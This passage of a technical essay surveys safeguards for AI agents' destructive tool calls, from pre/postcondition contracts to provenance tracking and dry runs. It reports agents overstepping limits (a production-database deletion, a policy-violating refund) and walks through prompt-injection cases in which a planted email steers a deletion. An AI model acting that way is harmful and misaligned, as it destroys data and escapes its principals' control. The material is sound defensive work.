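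Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and advises developers with many tools to reserve strict mode for those where a schema violation would cause real problems. For the volume agent, that is the deletion tool. The tools that list and measure volumes can stay broad, because the agent only has to retry a badly formed query.

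## Checking conditions before and after a call

The typed deletion tool accepts the identifier of any staging volume, even one that a colleague is using at that moment. To catch this mistake, software has to look up the volume's current state and compare it with a statement of what must be true. Computer scientists write such statements as Hoare triples, after the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969:

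{P} c {Q}

Here c is a command, P is its precondition and Q is its postcondition. The triple means that if P holds when c starts, and c finishes, then Q holds afterwards. It doesn't cover cases where P is false at the start or c never finishes. A programmer can use Hoare's logic to prove such triples from the program's text. But the company can't see the cloud provider's code, so its own software has to test P and Q each time the agent makes a call.

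Bertrand Meyer turned the two conditions into design by contract, a method for dividing responsibility between a routine and its caller. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) traces the method to 1992. The caller must make sure that P holds, and the routine must then deliver Q. For the volume agent, a failed precondition means the agent proposed a bad deletion, while a failed postcondition means the tool or the provider did something the contract doesn't describe. The method also has invariants, which must hold before and after every operation, such as "every production volume has a backup".

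### A contract for deleting a volume

The company could write this contract for its deletion tool:

```
{ v is in staging
  and no machine has v attached
  and a completed snapshot of v exists, less than 24 hours old,
      stored outside v and beyond the agent's reach }

delete_staging_volume(v)

{ v no longer exists
  and every other volume and snapshot is as it was }
```

The checks before and after the call would both have failed in the PocketOS case. According to Crane, Railway kept the backups inside the volume, so the third condition was false before the deletion. The deletion then removed the backups, which violates the last line.

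That last line is hard to test as written because other people create and change volumes all day. The company can instead require that this call remove nothing except v, and check that against the provider's audit log.

The tool server should evaluate all five conditions, using its own credential to read the facts. The model shouldn't supply those facts, because it may be relying on an old listing or on text that somebody planted.

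| Condition | Where the tool server looks | How the answer can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In staging | The company's table of volumes and environments | Someone tagged a production volume as staging |
| Nothing attached | The provider's live record of the volume | A colleague attaches it after the check |
| Recent snapshot elsewhere | The catalogue of a separate backup account | The snapshot exists but won't restore |
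| Volume gone | The provider's list, read after the call | The list lags behind the deletion |
| Nothing else removed | The provider's audit log | The log leaves out side effects |

If the server can't read one of the first three facts, it should treat the precondition as false and refuse the call. The contract can't check whether a colleague still needs the data, but it ensures that a copy survives until the snapshot expires.

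### ToolGate

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool a precondition and a postcondition. Their system keeps a record of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. It fills the record from the user's request and then runs a loop:

1. The model either answers the user or describes the kind of tool it needs.
2. A search ranks the tools that fit the description.
3. ToolGate takes the first tool and tests its precondition against the record. If the test fails, it moves to the next tool.
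4. It generates the arguments and runs the tool.
5. It tests the postcondition against the record and the tool's result. If the test succeeds, it adds the result to the record and returns to the first step.
6. If the test fails, it discards the result, rules the tool out and tries the next one. The run fails when no tools are left.

In one worked example, a weather service returns a temperature but omits the humidity that the postcondition requires. ToolGate discards the reply and queries a second weather service. This is sensible for tools that only fetch information.

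ToolGate's response to a failed postcondition would be dangerous for deletions. It runs the tool in step 4 and tests the postcondition in step 5, so the test can detect a loss but can't prevent it. Because ToolGate discards the result, its record still lists a volume that no longer exists. The loop then tries another tool, which might also delete things, and the model's standing instructions are to be "persistent and creative" after a failure. A harness for destructive tools should instead stop the agent when a postcondition fails. If the agent has 100 volumes to delete and tests after each one, an unexpected side effect caught after the first deletion damages only that volume's surroundings, because the other 99 deletions never run.

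ToolGate also tests the precondition too early for this purpose, before it generates the arguments. The test can therefore require that the record contain some volume identifier, but it can't check whether the chosen volume is in use. The company's server would have to test the precondition on the finished call.

Liu and colleagues guarantee that only results that satisfy their contracts enter the record, provided that the contracts are sound and the record starts out consistent. The guarantee does not cover the outside world.

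The experiments measure how many tasks agents complete, not how much harm the checks prevent. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, GPT-5.2 with the full system completed 57.0% on average. It completed 52.5% without the precondition tests, 46.2% without the postcondition tests, and 37.6% without either. Preconditions rejected 17.6% of attempted calls. Postconditions rejected another 11.8%, often because a tool had reported success but returned nothing.

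Some of these gains are based on few tasks. In repository management, ToolGate scored 45.5% and the best rival method scored 39.4%, a difference of two tasks out of 33 (15 against 13). The rejection counts are also puzzling. They include invented identifiers among the errors caught by preconditions, but the published algorithm tests preconditions before it generates any arguments.

### Rules about sequences of calls

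A contract on one tool looks only at the moment of the call. Some rules concern the order of calls, such as "take a snapshot before deleting". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that enforces such rules. In its language, the snapshot rule would look like this:

```
before(
  delete_staging_volume(volume=v), True,
  create_snapshot(volume=u),
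  u == v && state(snapshot_complete(v)) == true
)
```

The rule allows v to be deleted at step t only if the agent requested a snapshot of v at an earlier step t′. The second argument, `True`, applies the rule to every volume. The `state` part calls a read-only function, written by the tool's developer, that looks up a fact just before the deletion. Without this check, a snapshot that the agent requested but the provider never completed would satisfy the rule.

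Agent-C keeps a trace of every call with its arguments, its output and the facts it looked up. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together. Agent-C allows the call only if Z3 finds that some continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule, so it blocks the call if Z3 runs out of time. If no continuation could satisfy every rule, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models it can go back to an earlier point in the call, but with commercial models it has to request the whole call again.

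Rules about future calls are weaker. Agent-C can require a call to `close` after every call to `open`, but it can't block the call to `open`, because the agent might still close the file later. If the agent stops without closing it, the run ends with an error and the file stays open.

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never passes on a call that breaks the rules, assuming that the lookup functions report the true state and that no other process changes it. The second assumption fails for the company's volumes because engineers use them all day.

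The main test used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the researchers added 17 retail and 17 airline scenarios in which the customer wants something forbidden. In one of the original tasks, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund to PayPal, although its instructions prohibited this.

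| Retail tasks | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, ordinary tasks completed within policy | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, hostile scenarios in which harm occurred | 29.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5, hostile scenarios in which harm occurred | 3.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary tasks completed within policy | 11.3% | 42.1% |

Agent-C also scored 100% for obeying the policy in every setting. This score comes close to just testing whether the software works, because Agent-C refuses any call that breaks the encoded policy. The harm scores are stronger evidence because the researchers listed the malicious calls separately for each scenario, but there were only 17 scenarios. Looking up live facts seems to matter. AgentSpec, an older rule system that can't do this, obeyed the policy in 84.1% of ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B. With the same model, Agent-C took an average of 480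 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 for an unguarded agent.

### Compliance as a probability

Bhardwaj designs his contracts for models that may behave differently each time they run. Each contract contains preconditions, invariants, rules on what the agent may do, and recovery steps. He divides the invariants and rules into hard and soft constraints. The agent may briefly break the soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone. An agent satisfies a contract to the degree (p, δ, k) if the contract holds with probability at least p, deviations stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent recovers within k steps.

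Bhardwaj also models drift, in which an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its specification during a long session. If behaviour drifts at a rate α and recovery pulls it back at a faster rate γ, the expected drift stays within D* = α/γ. For an agent that recovers four times as fast as it drifts, expected drift would stay within 0.25 on his scale. The bound depends on drift following the random process he uses to describe it, and on the recovery steps working.

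Bhardwaj tested seven models in 1,980 sessions. Agents with contracts complied with 88% to 100% of hard constraints, and their drift stayed below 0.27. Recovery always succeeded for frontier models, but the success rate for other models was as low as 17%. The software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, which is unsurprising because nothing was monitoring those agents. Bhardwaj is the only author and has a patent pending on the method.

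This kind of guarantee suits a customer-service agent that slips into slang, because the agent can correct itself two replies later. It is a poor fit for deletion, because no number of recovery steps can restore a volume that had no backup. If each deletion independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that 100 deletions all comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The company should therefore enforce its deletion conditions in code on every call and rely on probabilistic guarantees only for behaviour that it can correct.

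### A proof with every call

Anyone who writes a rule permitting or forbidding particular calls has to anticipate every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) avoid this by stating only the condition that must hold. The agent has to supply a mathematical proof that its next call preserves that condition. A program called the Airlock controls all the agent's tools, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

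One of their examples is a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros. Once it has committed 900, it can prove that a booking capped at 1,100 stays within budget, but no proof exists for one capped at 1,200. Nobody has to set a limit for each booking, and the agent can spend the money in any order.

The Airlock works out what the agent must prove. Let C be the contract's constraints and v the part of the system's state that the agent can see. For a call with input i, the agent must prove that, for every active state s that would look like v and satisfies C:

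- the tool's model covers the call, which means that it allows at least one outcome from s;
- C holds in every state that the model allows during the call, including intermediate ones.

Without the first requirement, the agent could "prove" that an unmodelled call was safe, because the second requirement is trivially true when the model allows no outcomes. Together, the two requirements form the weakest precondition of the call, which is the least demanding condition on the starting state that still guarantees C. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the Airlock doesn't need to trust the agent or whatever wrote the proof.

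Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every instant from the contract's start to its close, even if the agent is malicious. They assume that the proof checker is sound and that the Airlock runs as specified. They also assume that the models of the tools include every state the real tools can reach, along with changes made by outsiders, and that the Airlock's own routine starts the contract in a compliant state and preserves compliance between calls.

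The second assumption is the hardest to meet with a cloud provider. Suppose PocketOS had used such a system with a model in which deleting a volume removes only that volume. An agent could have given a valid proof that the backups would survive, and the real call would still have destroyed them. The evidence for the approach is so far mathematical. The researchers formalised it in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, but they list no experiment with agents among their contributions, and the proofs in the sample travel session are only schematic.

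### Where the contracts come from

All these systems depend on correct contracts, even when they enforce them exactly. The most direct way to get a contract is to have an engineer who knows the tool write it. No error rate is available for handwritten contracts, because the studies that test other ways of producing contracts treat the handwritten ones as correct.

A model can also translate an existing policy document into rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. These differed from the handwritten rules, mostly by adding unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B achieved the same scores with both: full compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed. The test used one policy, one agent model and only ordinary customers. A missing rule might go unnoticed until a customer tried to exploit it.

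The third source is evidence about the tools. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, asked models to infer contracts for 100 invented tools from their names, descriptions, schemas, documentation and logs of past runs. Each contract lists what a tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. With documentation and logs, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the handwritten contract exactly for 77% of the tools.

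The researchers then used the contracts to choose which tool to show an agent at each step. When Opus inferred the contracts from documentation alone, the correct tool was shown in 84.1% of 283 steps. The documentation for a calendar search might describe its output as a list of events, for example, when the next tool needs the identifier of one event, and such a mismatch could hide the correct tool. When Opus also used logs, the figure rose to 100%. Agents using the contracts based on both sources completed 98.0% of tasks, compared with 99.0% for handwritten contracts and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools. Results would probably be worse with real tools, because most of the logs came from correct runs in the same benchmark and the tools only simulated their effects.

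The models did worst on risk, assigning the right label to between 63% and 67% of tools on average, depending on the evidence they saw. More documentation barely helped, perhaps because risk depends on the user's intentions and the company's policies. Suresh Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that delete, send or share.

A model that learns only from whether logged calls succeeded or failed can infer that a tool needs an identifier, because calls without one return an error. It has no reason to require a backup before a volume is deleted, because the deletion returns no error without one. Someone who knows what the data is worth has to add that condition. A model can draft the parts of the contract that describe how the tool works, but an engineer should write the parts that protect the data.

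### The gap between check and use

Even a correct contract can allow a bad deletion if the facts change after the check. Suppose the tool server finds at 10:00:00 that the volume isn't attached to any machine. At 10:00:02 a colleague attaches it to a test machine, and at 10:00:03 the deletion reaches the provider. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It grows to minutes or hours if the call has to wait for a person's approval. Checking again just before the call shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

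Version numbers can close the gap between the check and the call for a single object. Suppose the provider increases a volume's version number whenever anything about the volume changes. The tool server reads version 41 during its check and sends the deletion with the condition "only if the version is still 41". The provider compares the numbers and, if they match, deletes the volume, all in one indivisible step. If a colleague has attached the volume since the check, the version is 42 and the deletion fails. HTTP has a header called `If-Match` for such conditions. The method works only if attaching a volume counts as a change. It also misses changes to other objects, so a cleanup job could delete the volume's snapshot without affecting the volume's version.

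A lock can cover several objects. The tool server first marks the volume as reserved for deletion and places a hold on its snapshot. It then checks the conditions, deletes the volume and releases the reservation. The provider has to enforce both the reservation and the hold, because a lock that only the agent's tool server checks won't stop a colleague using the web dashboard. Locks also need an expiry time in case the server crashes while holding one. But if a slow server sends its deletion after the lock has expired, the conditions may have changed since the check. The provider can block these late deletions by numbering the locks and rejecting any request with an old number.

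The third method is to put the check inside the service that performs the deletion. In a database, a delete command can include the condition that the row's "attached to" field is empty. A cloud provider can likewise refuse to delete any attached volume. The check applies to every caller, including an agent that has found a token and bypassed the tool server. But the provider can check only the data it holds, which includes attachments but usually not the company's definition of staging or its backup rules. The company therefore needs the provider's check for attachments and a lock or hold for the snapshot.

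Ciliberto and colleagues require the proof to account for the time between reading the system's state and making the call. The Airlock publishes numbered readings of the state and, between the agent's calls, runs a control routine that waits or makes corrections. Each request specifies the reading it relies on and a number n. The proof must show that the call would still be safe after up to n more runs of that routine and any changes outsiders could make in the meantime. The Airlock refuses the call if more than n runs have passed or if the agent has made another call since the reading.

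This doesn't remove the need for locks. If a colleague can attach the volume at any time, an accurate model has to include that possibility, and the agent can't prove that the volume will still be unattached a moment later. To prove that, it would first have to call a tool that reserves the volume.

### Retrying a call safely

If the connection drops after the tool server sends a request and no reply arrives, the provider may have carried out the request or may never have received it. Repeating a request to delete one named volume does no further damage, as long as the provider never reuses identifiers. But if the first request succeeded, repeating "create a snapshot" can leave the company paying for two, and repeating "delete the oldest snapshot" destroys a second one.

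An idempotency key, a unique string that identifies one intended operation, makes retries safe. The harness generates the key, saves it and sends it with the request. The provider performs the operation and stores the key and the result in one indivisible step. If another request arrives with the same key and the same arguments, the provider returns the stored result and does nothing else. If the arguments differ, it should return an error, because the caller has used one key for two operations.

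The harness has to control the idempotency keys. If it reports a timeout to the model, the model may write the same call again, and a harness that treats this as a new operation will give it a new key. The provider then carries out both calls. The harness should retry with the old key until it learns the outcome, and only then let the model continue. These retries have to happen before the provider discards the key.

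Keys and version numbers work well together. Suppose the agent renames a volume on the condition that its version is 41, and the reply gets lost. The rename has raised the version to 42, so a plain retry fails, and the agent may conclude that somebody else changed the volume. If both requests carry the same key, the provider recognises the retry before it compares versions and returns the original success response.

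## Restricting where a call's arguments come from

An engineer asks the volume agent to read the storage-cleanup mailbox and delete the staging volumes that their owners have released. Anyone can write to that mailbox. An outsider sends a message saying that `stg-4f9a01c7`, where a colleague of the engineer keeps test results, has been released, and the agent calls `delete_staging_volume` with that identifier. The call fits its type, and the volume meets every condition in the tool's contract. The test results will be lost unless someone notices before the snapshot expires.

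The call would look the same if the volume's owner had written the message, so no check on the identifier or the volume can distinguish the two cases. The harness has to track the identifier's provenance, meaning where it came from, and check whether that source is authorized to choose a volume for deletion. An ordinary harness loses this information because the model's call doesn't record whether the identifier came from the engineer's request or from a message.

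### Rules written before the agent reads

One remedy is to decide which calls a task needs before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model turn the user's request into a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a comparison, a list of values or a text pattern. If the engineer names two volumes, the rule might be:

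```
allow delete_staging_volume
  when volume in ["stg-17c0be22", "stg-82be5d10"]
  fallback return "This volume is not part of the task."
```

Ordinary code then checks every call. It tries the rules that forbid calls first and blocks any call that matches no rule. The fallback for a blocked call can return an error to the model, ask the user or end the run. The company can also add fixed rules that the model's rules can't override, such as a ban on `delete_snapshot`.

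Some tasks need permissions that nobody could foresee from the request, so Progent's model may propose replacing the current policy after a tool returns a result. Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses, checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. If it does, Progent applies the new policy at once. Otherwise, the update needs approval. A hostile message may mislead the model that writes the policy, but the agent gains no new permission unless the approver agrees.

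This guarantee limits what the agent can do, but not who chooses the target. Suppose the request names no volumes, so the first policy allows the agent to delete any staging volume. After the agent reads the outsider's message, the model proposes allowing only `stg-4f9a01c7`. Because this change only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically and the deletion goes ahead. If the first policy had allowed no deletions, the same proposal would have needed approval.

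Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools. With GPT-4o and automatic approval of every new permission, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent. The initial policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

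Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo added permissions. When a person reviewed these updates and the initial policy, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject malicious recipients. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an independent reproduction on an open-weight model, measured an attack success rate of 2.6% under attacks adapted to the defence. That result is preliminary and comes from a very small test (n = 3).

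### A program fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records the origin of each value. It builds on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' output. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools.

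*CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor to CaMeL, explains how CaMeL connects them. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Before each call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and these tags, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the engineer asks the agent to delete the volume released in the newest message in the mailbox. The planner might write:

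```python
message = read_latest_message(mailbox="storage-cleanup")
volume = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which volume does this message release?", message)
delete_staging_volume(volume=volume)
```

The outsider's message then takes this path:

1. The interpreter fetches the message and records the outsider's address as its source. The planner never sees the text.
2. The quarantined model reads the message and returns `stg-4f9a01c7`. The interpreter records that `volume` depends on the message.
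3. The interpreter submits the deletion to the policy. The company's policy accepts an identifier only from the engineer's request or from a message by the volume's registered owner. The outsider isn't the owner, so the policy denies the call.

If the message had also told the agent to delete snapshots, that instruction would have had no effect, because the program contains no such call. Untrusted text can influence which of a program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones. This property is called control-flow integrity. The company's policy saved the test results; control-flow integrity alone would not have, because the attacker needed only the deletion already in the program.

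*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without policies, using attacks that falsify the data an agent relies on. The attacks succeeded in 49.1% of attempts against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Adding policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%. It fell to 0% when CaMeL also tracked the influence untrusted data has by determining which branch of the code runs. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

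In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL. The team divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, without policies. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had pasted untrusted text into its message to another. The receiving agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the attacker's words.

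The researchers closed this gap by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack then succeeded. However, GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these attacks can't show how much protection CaMeL would add for that model.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner commits to a program before seeing any data. If a result shows that the task needs another step, the program doesn't include it.

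In some runs, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine, and the program carried on. With the volume agent, a lookup that returned the closest match to a missing volume could lead the program to delete the wrong volume, even with no attacker involved. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the company would have to document its tools' outputs as carefully as their arguments.

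Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, criticise CaMeL's tracking because it updates a variable's record only on the branch that runs. A variable can also reveal a secret by staying unchanged, if the secret determines whether the program runs the line that would change it. CaMeL may still treat such a variable as public.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that labels every value. They used Lean to prove that secret or untrusted inputs can't affect results that should be independent of them, except by preventing the program from finishing. A program can include explicit exceptions that relax the protection against one of these kinds of input without weakening the protection against the other. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, while CaMeL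 completed half as many with its policies on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make CaMeL's programs hard to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* adds such advance checks using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keep the usual loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing earlier results. Their system, FIDES, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter of each label:

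T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Caro} ⊔ {Ben, Caro, Dev} = {Ben, Caro}

A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read it.

FIDES checks two kinds of policy before a call. The first applies to consequential calls, such as deletions, and can require that the choice of tool and every argument be trusted. It would block the outsider's deletion, because the identifier came from an untrusted message. The second applies to calls that send information, and can require that every recipient have permission to read it.

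These labels spread quickly because a model's reply may depend on anything in the conversation. Once the model has read one untrusted email, the harness has to treat all its later calls as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing such an email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model to summarise its contents into another variable. A policy can then require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body.

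When the model needs to know something about the hidden text to choose its next step, it can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a list of options. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. FIDES includes the type of the answer in the answer's label, so a policy can let the agent act on a single untrusted bit.

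That exception is too permissive for deletions. If the question is "Has the owner released this volume?", an attacker who controls the one-bit answer can get the volume deleted. Garby and colleagues add that an auditor can't tell from a given run whether an exception of this kind is harmless or a real leak.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes in the last case, but the researchers inspected them and judged them harmless or wrongly scored. The researchers had labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would choose. The tests left out the restricted answers, so they provide no evidence about that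 exception.

The cost appears when no one is attacking:

| AgentDojo tasks | Completed by an ordinary agent | Completed with labels and policies, nothing hidden | Completed by FIDES with policies | Share where the right action depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
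| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding untrusted data recovers some of the lost tasks in every group except travel. The travel policies already allow most of the necessary calls, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model can't recover every banking task, because many ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

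### Limiting what one session combines

A company that can't track individual values can restrict the agent as a whole. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published that October, lists three properties an agent may have:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta advises that an agent have at most two of these three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The "two" refers to the number of properties, so the rule does not require two approvers.

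The volume agent has all three properties when it reads the open mailbox. The company could filter out messages from anyone but authenticated colleagues, or run the agent in a test account that holds nothing valuable. It could also limit the agent to listing candidates for deletion and have a person make each deletion. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if no attack can use all three properties. For example, an agent could do research on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

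The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns stolen data, but Meta's third property also covers deletions. It is easier to apply than CaMeL or FIDES because nobody has to label individual values, but it is much coarser, since it treats a session that reads one outside email like one that reads thousands. Meta warns that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database without any hostile text prompting it, and the rule allows an agent that reads only trusted input to have both of the other properties.

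### Deciding which sources to trust

The company still has to decide who may choose a volume for deletion. If its policy accepts identifiers only from the engineer's request, the agent can't do the mailbox task, because genuine releases arrive by email too. Accepting releases from the registered owner makes the task possible, but the company then has to authenticate senders and keep the list of owners current. It also has to decide what happens when an owner is on leave and a colleague forwards the message.

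Each exception can introduce an error. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on these grounds, since its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Having a model write the policies saves work, but the model can misread the task. Defences also tend to block too much when a task changes while it is under way. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, the GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than with none.

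Data also loses its label when it leaves the system that tracks labels. Suppose the agent copies the outsider's identifier into a maintenance ticket, and another session reads the ticket the next day. Unless the ticket system stores the label, the identifier will appear to come from the company's own records. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which traces how untrusted content influenced later tool calls after a run has finished. It can show the company where the label disappeared, but it runs too late to stop the deletion.

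For the deletion tool, the company can treat an unlabeled argument as untrusted and refuse the call. If the company wants to allow exceptions, the harness can hold the call for a person to review and show them that the identifier came from an outsider's email.

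## Dry runs, previews and recoverable changes

Even when the right person supplies a volume's identifier, the deletion may destroy more than that person expects. It may also delete the volume's backups, as happened at PocketOS. Similarly, a database query may match far more rows than its writer intended, or a build script may also delete source files. A gate can catch these unexpected effects only if it has information about them before they become final.

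Software can preview changes by calculating them without applying them, applying them in a transaction it can roll back, or applying them to a copy that someone can merge later.

### Calculating the changes

Terraform, a tool made by the company HashiCorp, manages cloud resources from a configuration file. Engineers list the volumes, machines and networks that should exist, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes resources until the cloud matches the list. To remove a volume, an agent would delete its entry from the file. The `plan` command then works in three steps, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*:

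1. It reads the current state of the existing resources.
2. It compares the configuration with that state.
3. It proposes the actions that would make the two match.

None of these steps changes a resource. The harness can read the proposed actions and refuse any plan that deletes something other than the requested volume. This also catches a less obvious mistake, where changing one database setting forces Terraform to delete the database and create an empty one. The harness should choose the command's options itself, because with `-refresh=false` Terraform doesn't read the current state first, and HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

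Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, performs dry runs on the server. Its first version ran on the user's own computer and never contacted the server, so, as Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains, it missed the server's validation and any changes the server would make to the request. In the newer version, which Kubernetes' *API Overview* documents, the caller adds `dryRun=All` to an ordinary request. The server fills in default values, runs the admission controllers (plug-ins that can alter or reject a request) and validates the result, then returns the object it would have stored without storing anything. The `kubectl diff` command shows how that object differs from the live one.

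Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can dry-run a deletion can also carry it out. The dry-run parameter is also easy to get wrong, because a request with `?dryRun` and no value makes the change for real. The harness should therefore hold the credential, set the parameter itself and give the agent a tool that can only perform dry runs.

A dry run also misses what happens after the storage step. When someone deletes a Kubernetes object that needs cleanup, the server first marks it with a deletion time. Other programs then clean up, and the server removes the object when they have finished. If one of those programs deletes the disk behind the object, the dry run doesn't show this, because the dry run stops before the server stores the mark.

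### Running the change and rolling it back

The harness can run the real command inside a database transaction, which is a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. Other users normally can't see the changes until the harness commits the transaction, and it can roll back the transaction instead to undo them.

As an illustration, suppose an engineer asks a database agent to delete a test customer's 12 expired bookings. The agent should require both conditions, but it joins them with `OR`:

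```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM bookings
  WHERE customer_id = 4181 OR status = 'expired';
-- The database reports 48,212 deleted rows.
ROLLBACK;
```

The harness follows a fixed rule to commit if the count matches the number in the engineer's request and roll back otherwise. Here the numbers differ, so it rolls back and returns an error with both numbers, and the agent can correct its query. No bookings are lost, and nobody had to answer an approval request.

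The expected row count has to come from the engineer or a fixed limit, because a model that misunderstood the task might predict 48,212 rows and pass the check. The harness must also open and close the transaction itself and accept only one command at a time. Otherwise, the agent could include a `COMMIT` in its SQL.

The agent can delete the expected number of rows but the wrong ones, for example if its query has the wrong customer number and that customer also has 12 bookings. The harness can catch this by having the database return the deleted rows and checking the customer number on each. Deleting a booking may also delete its payment records in another table. PostgreSQL leaves those deletions out of the count, so the harness should check the related tables before it commits.

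A rollback can't undo every effect of a command. MySQL commits automatically when it runs `DROP TABLE`, so a rollback can't restore the deleted table. It also can't recall an email that another program sent in response to a command.

An open transaction locks the deleted rows, so colleagues who want to change them have to wait. The wait is negligible when software applies a rule within milliseconds, but a person may take 20 minutes to decide. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for running agents' actions safely, lets users hold a transaction open until they decide whether to keep the result. The researchers acknowledged that this reduces performance and offered an alternative, in which the transaction commits at once and a model writes a second command to reverse it. This avoids the wait, but the reversing command may be wrong.

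### Working on a copy

A copy suits changes that take hours or have to wait for a person. Copying a large database in full is slow, so many systems use copy-on-write. The copy initially shares all its data with the original, and the system separately stores only the parts that change. Some database services call these copies branches. The agent makes its changes on a branch, a program or a person compares the branch with the original, and the company then applies the changes or deletes the branch.

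Applying the changes is the hard part, because customers keep making bookings in the original database while the agent works on the branch. Replacing the original with the branch would lose those bookings. If the database can't merge the two, the company has to run the command again on the live data. If the command deleted 12 expired bookings on the branch and 300 more have expired since, the second run would delete 312. The company can catch this by running the command in a transaction and committing it only if the number of deletions matches the number on the branch.

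### What goes wrong when agents use files

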